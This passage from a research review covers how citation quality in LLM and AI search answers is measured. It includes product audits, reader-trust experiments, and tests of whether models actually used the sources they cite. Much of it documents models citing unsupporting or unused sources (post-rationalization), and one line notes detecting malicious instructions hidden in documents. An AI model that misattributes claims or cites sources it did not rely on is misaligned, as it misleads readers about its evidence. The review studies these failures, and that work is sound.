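Excluding such sentences takes judgment. A reader may want a source for the calorie count, and under Rashkin and colleagues' definition, a conclusion that follows from a source by simple arithmetic is attributable to it. It is even less clear whether to exclude sentences from the model's own knowledge. They have no source among the passages, but a reader has more reason to worry about them than about a sentence that repeats the question.

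How a metric treats uncited sentences can change which system scores highest. Xu and colleagues scored models in two ways, once with a penalty for missing citations and once on cited sentences only. Llama-3-70b narrowly beat GPT-4o with the penalty (0.91 to 0.90) and lost without it (0.93 to 0.95). LongCite-8B, which was trained to cite, scored 0.56 with the penalty and 0.85 without it. LongCite's developers had ranked their models above commercial ones using their own metric. Xu and colleagues suspect that the metric favored long answers with many sentences that need no citation, because it gives each such sentence a full score.

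CiteEval also replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a rating from 1 to 5. The grader sees all the retrieved passages, including those the model didn't cite, and lists changes that would improve the citations, such as deleting a misleading source or adding missing evidence. The grader then bases the rating on these changes, so it can mark down a citation that supports the sentence but isn't a sensible choice. In one example, a model cites the script of a science fiction film for the concept of inertia when a physics source was available.

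Xu and colleagues then measured how closely several metrics correlated with human ratings of individual sentences, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. ALCE's recall reached 0.41. A similar metric that used GPT-4o as the grader and allowed for partial support reached 0.61, and CiteEval's own metric, also built on GPT-4o, reached 0.73. These results favor CiteEval partly because the annotators followed its guidelines, which cover credibility and redundancy as well as support. Entailment tests don't try to measure credibility or redundancy. ALCE's low correlation is therefore good evidence that support is only part of what makes a citation good, but weaker evidence that ALCE measures support badly.

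### Choosing a grader

Entailment models need little compute and give the same answer every time. An LLM judge needs more compute but can follow detailed instructions and explain its verdict. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 as a judge reached about 85% accuracy on answers from the search engine New Bing. The researchers warned that it might be biased toward its own output, since New Bing also ran on GPT-4. *AttributionBench* (2024) tested graders on a larger collection of human-labeled examples and found the task still very challenging, even for GPT-4 and a GPT-3.5 model trained for it.

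The collection combines four datasets, and Ding and colleagues used them in 2026 to find out whether a grader that works on one also works on the others. They compared eight automatic scorers on 1,610 examples, and tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on a smaller sample. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen supported sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for four of the scorers and the judge:

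| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (specialists' questions) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and MiniCheck is a model trained to check claims against documents. The entailment model scored best of the eight methods on short claims but was close to guessing on long answers, where BERTScore did best. On the search engine data, counting shared words did about as well as any other method.

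Long evidence may explain the entailment model's failure. The evidence averages 103 words in AttributedQA and 321 in LFQA, and a model trained on short pairs may struggle to combine facts from many sentences. Doubling the amount of text it could read didn't help. On HAGRID, another set with long answers but short quoted evidence, the same model did best of all, with 0.80. Ding and colleagues present this as a pattern and leave the cause open. The pattern also comes from only one model, and a second entailment model scored 0.72 on LFQA. They didn't test TRUE, so we don't know whether ALCE has the same weakness. It would be worth checking, because three joined ALCE passages come to about 300 words, close to the LFQA average.

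The scorer with the best average on existing datasets can be a poor choice for a new one. Ding and colleagues simulated this choice by picking a scorer based on three of the four datasets and testing it on the fourth. Its AUROC was on average 0.17 below that of the best scorer for the new dataset. The gap was only 0.04 when they used MiniCheck for every dataset, so MiniCheck is a decent default when nobody can label any data.

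Claude Opus 4.8 always scored well above chance, and it did far better than the others on ExpertQA. But it cost about 100 times as much to run, and 15% of its attempts produced no usable score. The experiment also cut the evidence off at 1,500 characters, or roughly 250 words, so the judge often had incomplete evidence on LFQA and might do better with the full text.

Human labels are still needed when several models act as judges. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 examples. The two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that if each judge applies a different standard for how much support is enough, a majority vote only averages those standards. It recommends anchoring the scores to examples with trusted labels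 instead.

A simple way to do this is to measure the judge's errors on a labeled sample and correct for them:

true support rate = (judge's rate − false accept rate) / (correct accept rate − false accept rate)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the supported sentences in a labeled sample and 30% of the unsupported ones. If it then accepts 75% of a system's sentences, the estimated share that are actually supported is (0.75 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 69%. The sample should come from the same kinds of questions and sources the system handles, because the judge's error rates may differ on others. It also has to be large enough to measure both rates. A few dozen unsupported sentences give only a rough estimate of how often the judge wrongly accepts them.

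### When the human labels are wrong

When two strong models agree with each other and disagree with people, the people may be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues measured how often this happens with long research reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one first-author paper in the area. The specialists proposed research questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and each specialist chose three reports to check.

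The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. They had made 120 of these false, for instance by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualifier or attributing a finding to the wrong source. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They got 60.8% right without assistance. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have accepted many of the altered ones.

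The specialists then reviewed the same claims three more times, each time seeing an AI agent's verdict and reasoning before deciding whether to change their answer. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first agent and 90.9% after the third. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because in the first of these rounds the specialists corrected none of the 16 wrong answers that the agent shared. They also kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the agent was wrong, so they weren't simply deferring to the agent.

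This task is much harder than comparing a sentence with the source it cites. The specialists had to judge whether each claim was true according to the research literature as a whole, which could take hours for a single claim. The 60.8% therefore shouldn't be read as the error rate for ordinary citation checks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, where the evidence was a short quotation, the two people agreed on 91% of pairs, though both could have been wrong on some of those.

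Mistaken labels may still explain some of the poor results on older datasets. When Huang and colleagues ran their own checking agent on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it matched the labels 84.6% of the time. After reviewing the disagreements, they put its accuracy at 94.7%. Experts who relabeled disputed examples from ExpertQA also often agreed with the agent. Wrong labels may therefore be part of the reason all eight of Ding and colleagues' scorers did little better than guessing on ExpertQA.

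The agent, called DeepFact-Eval, scored 83.4% on the final version of the new benchmark, at a cost of $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. The best of the older fact-checking programs scored 58.5%. But in two of the three review rounds, the specialists who settled the benchmark's final labels were reading DeepFact-Eval's verdicts. Where they accepted a mistaken argument from it, the benchmark now counts that mistake as correct, so DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably somewhat smaller than it looks.

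## How often search and research tools cite sources that do not support them

An AI search product combines a model with a search index, hidden instructions and an interface, and the company can change any of these at any time. Results from testing a model on fixed passages may not apply to the product. Auditors therefore ask the product questions as a user would, then check the pages it cites.

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang sent 1,450 questions to four products in February and March 2023. The questions included past Google searches, recent posts from "Explain Like I'm Five" and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. For each answer, one of 34 trained online workers opened the cited pages and applied the "according to" test by Rashkin and colleagues. Every statement about the world needed a citation, including obvious ones such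 as "The Pope is Catholic". The workers also rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

| Product | Sentences fully supported (recall) | Citations that support their sentence (precision) | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

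The average recall of 51.5% weights each product equally, so YouChat, which often gave no citations, lowers it considerably. The other three products average 65%.

Liu and colleagues also found that products with more precise citations seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. Calculating the correlation from the four averages in the table gives the same figure, so it apparently rests on four data points, too few for a general rule. Their explanation is still plausible. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its citations were accurate but did not answer the question.

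### News

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, covers ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, and they graded the tools' replies by hand.

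The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 had the highest, at 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the article.

These figures don't measure how often everyday answers contain bad citations. The tools had to trace quotations to their origin, which is a different task from citing a page they had just read. Some of the publishers also blocked some of the tools, and the researchers ran each query only once. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although the two companies had a partnership. Checking whether sources support claims would miss this problem, because a copy supports a claim as well as the original does, but the credit and the reader's visit go to another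 site.

Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants' answers to news questions. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue and 31% had serious sourcing problems. EBU (2025) adds that 20% had major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information. The 31% covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so it includes answers that cite no source as well as answers that their source contradicts.

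Google's Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. ASIS International puts its rate of sourcing problems at 72%, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. It also reports that an earlier BBC study found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, and that the comparable figure had since fallen to 37%.

### Checking every statement against every source

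A product can list a page that supports a statement and still attach the wrong link to it. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, separate these failures by building two grids. Both have a row for each statement in the answer and a column for each listed source. One grid records which sources the statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. Here is an invented answer with the two grids combined:

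| Statement | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artemisia was born in Rome. | cited, supports | supports | |
| She joined the Florentine academy in 1616. | cited | supports | supports |
| She died in Naples. | | | cited |

Three scores follow from the grids:

- citation accuracy = citations that support their statement / all citations = 1/3
- citation thoroughness = citations that support their statement / all supporting pairs = 1/4
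- unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / all relevant statements = 1/3

The second statement has a wrong citation but is still supported, because two other listed pages back it. A reader could find that evidence by opening every link, but would not find any for the third statement that way.

The researchers ran 303 questions through the products' public websites, with results as of August 27, 2025. Of these, 168 were debate questions with a slant, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and specialists had contributed the other 135. A language model, GPT-5 by default, made about 80,000 judgments of support. On 100 of these checks, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones, which is moderate. These are the results for citation accuracy, where "deep research" covers any mode that works longer and writes a report:

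| Company | Quick search | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| You.com | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Microsoft | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Google | not tested | 50.3% |

OpenAI's two modes both ran on GPT-5, yet their scores differ by 48 points, so the underlying model is evidently a poor guide to a product's citations. Longer research didn't always help. You.com's second research mode, ARI, listed about 199 sources per answer but had an accuracy of only 39.3%.

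The paper gives Google's accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another, and it counts nine systems but lists results for eleven. The scores for unsupported statements look less reliable than those for citation accuracy. Perplexity's deep research mode supposedly had no support for 97.5% of its relevant statements, although 58% of its citations were accurate. For three other systems, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%. The second figure is a share of the relevant statements only, so this would be an odd coincidence and may point to a calculation mistake.

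### Medical questions

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 common medical questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They used software called SourceCheckup to grade 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. In an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the software's grades matched the consensus of three physicians 88% of the time.

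Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers had at least one statement that their sources didn't fully support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Those two figures describe the same output, though the second sounds much worse. They also suggest that the failures cluster. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of failing, only 17% of five-statement answers would pass in full (0.7^5), but more than half of the answers passed. Unless the answers were very short, some questions must have produced many bad citations and others none.

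Even a source that supports a medical statement can be a poor basis for acting on it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, recommends also checking the study's design, date and population, none of which these audits score.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, compared 14 models as deep research agents. They gave every model the same kind of search tools and instructions, so the results apply to the models in this setup and not to the companies' own research products. Software extracted each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. It then checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic and whether the page supported the facts. Language models made the last two judgments. These are the results for eight of the 14:

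| Model | Link works | Same topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

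All eleven commercial models had working links for more than 94% of their citations, but the cited sources supported only 39 to 77% of the claims checked. A reader who clicks a link and only glances at the headline will often miss that the source does not support the claim.

Several of the scoring rules could make the support scores too low. For example, when a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software assigns it to all the preceding uncited sentences as well. Suppose a model writes two sentences about Artemisia's marriage from memory, then one about the academy with a link to a museum page. If the page covers only the academy, one claim passes and two fail. The rule in Zhang and colleagues' test on clinical guidelines would assign the link only to the last sentence, and it would pass. Some models use a closing citation to cover the whole paragraph, so neither rule is right for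 every model.

The software also checks each citation separately. If a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations fail. ALCE avoids this by joining the cited passages before checking them.

For the topic check, the software cuts each page off at 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether it did the same for the fact check. If it did, any claim supported only by text past the cutoff would have failed. The grader also marked uncertain cases as failures. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to adjust the grader but don't report how often its verdicts matched theirs, so readers can't correct the scores for its errors.

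The sample appears to be smaller than stated. The paper describes 130 questions, but the reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions and are impossible with 130. All the researchers work for the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers and present their own evaluation method, which is a reason to want a replication, though it can't lower a score by itself.

Even generous corrections would probably leave many unsupported claims, since audits that used other rules also found many. The exact percentages and the ranking of models with similar scores are much less certain.

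### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search. They capped the number of tool calls, meaning searches and page visits, at seven levels. The share of claims with support fell for both models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
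| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates of working links and topical relevance stayed above 92% throughout. GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points, or 79% of its initial value, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22 points, or 28%. The researchers report an average fall of about 42%, which is the mean of the two percentage-point drops. They conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to state facts accurately.

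The average depends heavily on the two ends of the range. Between 10 and 100 calls, GPT-5.4 fell by 9 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 16, even though Claude Opus 4.6 looks more resilient overall. Most of GPT-5.4's fall came in two sharp drops, one at each end of the range.

The samples also seem to be small. With a cap of ten calls, Claude Opus 4.6 had 92.3% working links and 74.4% supported claims, which fits 36 and 29 out of 39. Its other results fit samples of about 50 claims or fewer, and GPT-5.4's fit samples of up to about 140. The 80.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 at two calls could be 8 out of 10, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. That range includes the 57.9% it scored at 150 calls. The steady decline over seven levels makes chance a less likely explanation, but claims from the same report tend to fail together, so a few bad reports could shift a whole row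 of results.

The paper's two experiments also gave different scores for the same models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% in the comparison of 14 models, lower than at any cap in this experiment. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% in that comparison, higher than at every cap except two calls. Something other than the cap, perhaps the choice of questions, must affect the scores a good deal.

The scoring rules could produce part of the decline even if the model handled its sources equally well at every cap. With a higher cap, a model can read more and write a longer report, with more specific claims and more sentences that combine several pages. Sentences that combine pages fail more often when the grader looks at one page at a time, and longer paragraphs contain more uncited sentences that the grader counts under the closing citation. The model can also use fewer calls than the cap allows, so the first column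 doesn't show how many searches it ran.

More research may also lead a system to make more citation errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) studies a deep research system in which several sub-agents each write a one-page research note and a separate writer turns the notes into a report. Each note numbers its references from [1], so [2] in one note refers to a different page from [2] in another. The writer has to track which page each number refers to, and it can also repeat a mistake from a note without ever seeing the page. More research would give it more notes to merge.

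DeepTRACE mostly found the opposite, since three of the four companies with both modes had more accurate citations in deep research than in quick search. But those modes differ in many ways besides the number of searches. A cleaner test would score the same reports under several rules, with full pages and combined sources, and record the searches made. Until then, developers have good reason to check long reports more carefully but little reason to limit a system to two tool calls. The experiment didn't measure how much of the question a two-call report answers.

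### Newer models

The models in all these product audits are now out of date. *DailyReport (2026)*, a June benchmark of search agents on everyday tasks, still found that the accuracy of references was particularly limited and that claims didn't always agree with their sources. Claude Opus 5 is newer than any model in Onweller and colleagues' test. The closest evidence for it is Zhang and colleagues' test, in which most of its quotations didn't support the whole claim. The model was given the relevant text and didn't have to search, but the result suggests that models that are otherwise much stronger can still cite sources that only partly support their claims.

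### Why the audits disagree

The choice of questions strongly affects scores. In the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues, recall was 63.4% on Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% on the Oxford essay questions. A web page can state a short fact outright, but few contain a ready answer to an essay question. An audit of debate and research questions will therefore produce lower scores than one based on typical searches.

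The definition of "support" can matter even more. Jeong counted partial support separately in the OpenBioRQ audit of 4,649 real citations to medical sources. The source supported the whole claim for 37.4% of the citations and part of it for another 46.7%. Counting partial support therefore raises the share of supported citations from 37% to 84%. The grader saw only titles and abstracts, so some of the partial cases may have had full support in the body of the paper.

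Audits also differ in how they score citations to two pages that support a sentence only when taken together. Liu and colleagues count both citations as good, while Onweller and colleagues count both as failures.

Audits differ in how they treat pages their software can't read. In DeepTRACE, about 15% of URLs returned an error, often because of a paywall, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left them out of the scores that depended on the page's text. Onweller and colleagues count blocked and paywalled pages as links that don't work. If 85 of 100 cited pages are readable and 60 of those support their claims, support is 71% with the unreadable pages left out and 60% with them counted as failures. Neither figure shows whether a subscriber who opened the other 15 pages would find support for the claims.

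The grader also makes errors, and which of two graders is stricter can vary with the model being graded. Jeong's second grader was more lenient than the first overall, but it rejected 64.9% of the 97 citations from GLM-5.1, while the first rejected 56.7%.

Scores from different audits therefore don't belong in one ranking. Comparing models within a single audit is safer, though a rule such as the one for closing citations can still favor a particular writing style. Someone choosing a product for a hospital or a newsroom would learn more by testing it on a few dozen of their own questions and having a person read the cited pages.

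### Do readers check?

Citations protect a reader only if somebody opens them. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Self-reported habits aren't very reliable, so experiments are more useful here.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Yifan Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online to each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The links were the top Google results for the answer for some participants, and were picked at random from other people's questions for the rest. Moving the mouse over a citation number showed the web address.

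People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), though 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. Moving the mouse over the citation number counted as a check, so probably fewer people would have read the cited page.

People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The two kinds of citation look the same until someone checks them, so the difference probably came from people who had checked. When people had checked a random citation, they gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations, so checking seems to have removed the benefit of a bad citation. But people chose when to check, and those who already doubted an answer may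 have been more likely to do so. The experiment can't separate the effect of that doubt from the effect of what they found.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Reference links raised trust and willingness to share the answer. Invalid links, including broken and invented ones, raised both as much as valid links did. The effect was larger among people with less education.

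The two experiments differ on whether participants trusted bad links less than good ones. This may be because a link taken from someone else's unrelated question is easy to recognize as wrong, while an invented link can look right. Li and Aral's sample is also far larger and closer to the general public.

Li and Aral found that people who trusted the answers more clicked more but spent less time evaluating them, so a click is weak evidence that someone checked the source carefully. Colored highlights showing how confident the model was in each part of its answer lowered trust, whether that confidence was high or low. A company that wants people to trust its search tool therefore has more to gain from adding links than from showing doubt, and in this experiment the quality of the links didn't matter.

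## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can point to a real document that supports a sentence and still mislead readers about where the sentence came from. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement, the model received the document, and the document helped cause the statement.

In an example about the capital of Germany, one document names the capital and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that post-rationalizes may match on the word "Berlin" alone and cite the nightlife document. A test of whether the cited document supports the answer would catch that mistake, but it would pass a post-rationalized citation to the document that names the capital.

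The problem also occurs outside answers from retrieved documents. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning, describes how a model can cite a real authority and state its content correctly even when its verdict doesn't depend on that authority.

To find out whether a model used a source, researchers have to change what the model reads or its internal state, and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

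### Planting words in another passage

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt should not change a faithful citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model answered real users' questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so a model that cites the altered passage for it has probably just matched the words.

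Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had marked the passage as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. These rates apparently cover only the cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer, which were 63 to 70% of the total.

The paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations". This figure is how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers could be very different. Two features of the setup may have raised the figure. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original. Cohere's template also has the model write the answer once without citations before it writes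 the version with them.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and allowed exactly one citation per sentence. In one example, they asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

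They also added a control that the original test lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they measured that rate and subtracted it:

attributable rate = rate of citing the passage with the planted words − rate of citing it without them

These are the results for Natural Questions:

| Passage that received the words | What counts as following them | With the words | Without | Attributable rate |
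|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | The same sentence cites it | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| Taken from a different question | The same sentence cites it | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 10.8% |
| Already cited for another sentence | Any sentence cites it | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9% |

The bottom row shows why the control matters. The researchers chose those passages because the answer already cited them, so the rate without any planting is 100% by construction. The 58 of 69 (84%) therefore reflects how they picked the passages and isn't evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When they counted only citations on the sentence in question, 9 of the 69 (13%) followed the planted words. Wallat and colleagues seem to have counted citations for the same statement too, so this objection doesn't invalidate their 55%.

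The control in the top row is guaranteed to be zero. Removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the software always picked the most probable token, so the model would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage.

The rate varied between datasets. It was 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which also use Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which of those differences matters, and they warn against quoting a rate from one dataset as a property of the model.

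The researchers then tested three search agents that others had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. On Natural Questions, the agents followed the planted words 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the time, about as often as the original model. On RAGTruth, one agent, R-Search, did worse than the original (5.9% against 2.9%). The researchers conclude that rewarding right answers teaches a model nothing about citing honestly. This is slightly too strong, because the confidence interval for one agent, Search-R1, runs from a fall of 6.9 points, which would halve the rate, to a rise of 4.2. The agents had also learned to search in several steps, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the questions.

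If a model cites a passage because of words planted there, that doesn't prove its answer came from memory. In the Joker example, the model may well have read Ledger's name in the passage about him and then attached the wrong label. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which a model that cites the altered passage is obeying the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words are there. A passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to answering the question. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits.

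The test can also miss post-rationalization. A model could answer every question from its weights, then look carefully for the passage that best supports each answer, and never follow the planted words.

### Removing a source

If a source helped cause a statement, the statement should become less likely without it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used this idea to score every sentence in the documents a model receives:

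1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Keep or remove each sentence at random, with equal chances, and compute the probability p that the model would write its original answer from what is left. Repeat this 32 times or more.
3. Find the weights that best predict these probabilities:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v is 1 if a sentence is kept and 0 if it is removed, and w is that sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which can take any value, unlike a probability, which must be between 0 and 1. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes small scores to zero, and 32 repetitions can be enough for a document with 98 sentences.

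For one test question, a Llama model had to name the artist who has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. It answered Steven Wilson. That answer needs both facts, and the two top-scoring sources each supply one. The first (7.96) covers the album's release, and the second (5.17) lists King Crimson among the acts he has worked with.

ContextCite can find a passage that the model misread, which a search for supporting passages would overlook. It can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. When such an instruction changed the answer, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

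The method has trouble with sentences that depend on each other. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the method may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that the method may find no source for a fact stored in the model's weights, even if a passage contains it. This is by design, but it could confuse a user who sees the fact in the passage.

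### Two passages that each suffice

Removal gives odd results when sources repeat each other. Suppose a museum page and an encyclopedia entry both give 1616 as the year when Artemisia Gentileschi joined the academy, with these invented probabilities:

| What the model receives | Probability that it writes "1616" |
|---|---|
| Neither page | 0.1 |
| The museum page | 0.9 |
| The encyclopedia entry | 0.9 |
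| Both | 0.9 |

Removing either page alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one source at a time, as *ProvenAI* does, gives both an influence of zero. But removing both lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the answer depends on having at least one of them.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit, handles this differently. It averages what each source adds over every order in which the sources could arrive. The museum page adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second:

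credit = ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.4

The encyclopedia entry also gets 0.4. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) does the same calculation for two interchangeable AI models to show that the Shapley value can't reveal redundancy. Each model gets credit even though the other could replace it.

Equal credit is reasonable if the aim is to reward publishers. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes Shapley values for dividing credit among the sources of AI search answers. It works from the question, the retrieved sources and the finished answer, without rerunning the model with sources removed. It therefore needs less than 7% of the resources used by a standard way to estimate Shapley values, but it can't show which source the model used.

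ContextCite's random removals also give each of two interchangeable pages some credit, because the other page is gone half of the time. With five interchangeable pages, a page matters only when the other four are all gone, which happens one time in 16. Its average effect on the probability is then 0.8/16, or 0.05, and the fitting method may well round all five scores down to zero, so the answer would appear to have no source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect problems in such cases and suggest testing whether the scores predict the results of a few more removals.

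In the table, each page was sufficient by itself, so neither was necessary. Removing pages can't show which one the model drew on, and it may have drawn on both. Wallat and colleagues' definition requires a causal effect but doesn't specify how to count one in this case. A developer can at least remove each source by itself and then all the supporting sources together.

The model's weights can supply the answer just as a page can. If the model would write "1616" without any documents, the first row of the table also becomes 0.9, and removing pages has no effect. This is probably common for well-known facts.

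### Changing the fact

A researcher can test whether a model's answer came from its weights or from the documents it was given by making the two disagree. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a date or other number that appeared in both the model's answer and its passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had used the passages if it repeated the false value, and that it had answered from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded unclear cases.

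In one example, the researchers changed a date in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages. In another, the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967.

For the Qwen2.5 models, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share, 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

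These rates depend on how believable the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date 4.6% of the time when the researchers moved it by two to five years, 8.2% when they moved it by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date is behaving sensibly, so the small changes are probably the fairest test. The largest Qwen model often repeated the false date but added that it looked wrong, for example when the passages put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029. The researchers count these 140 cases as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

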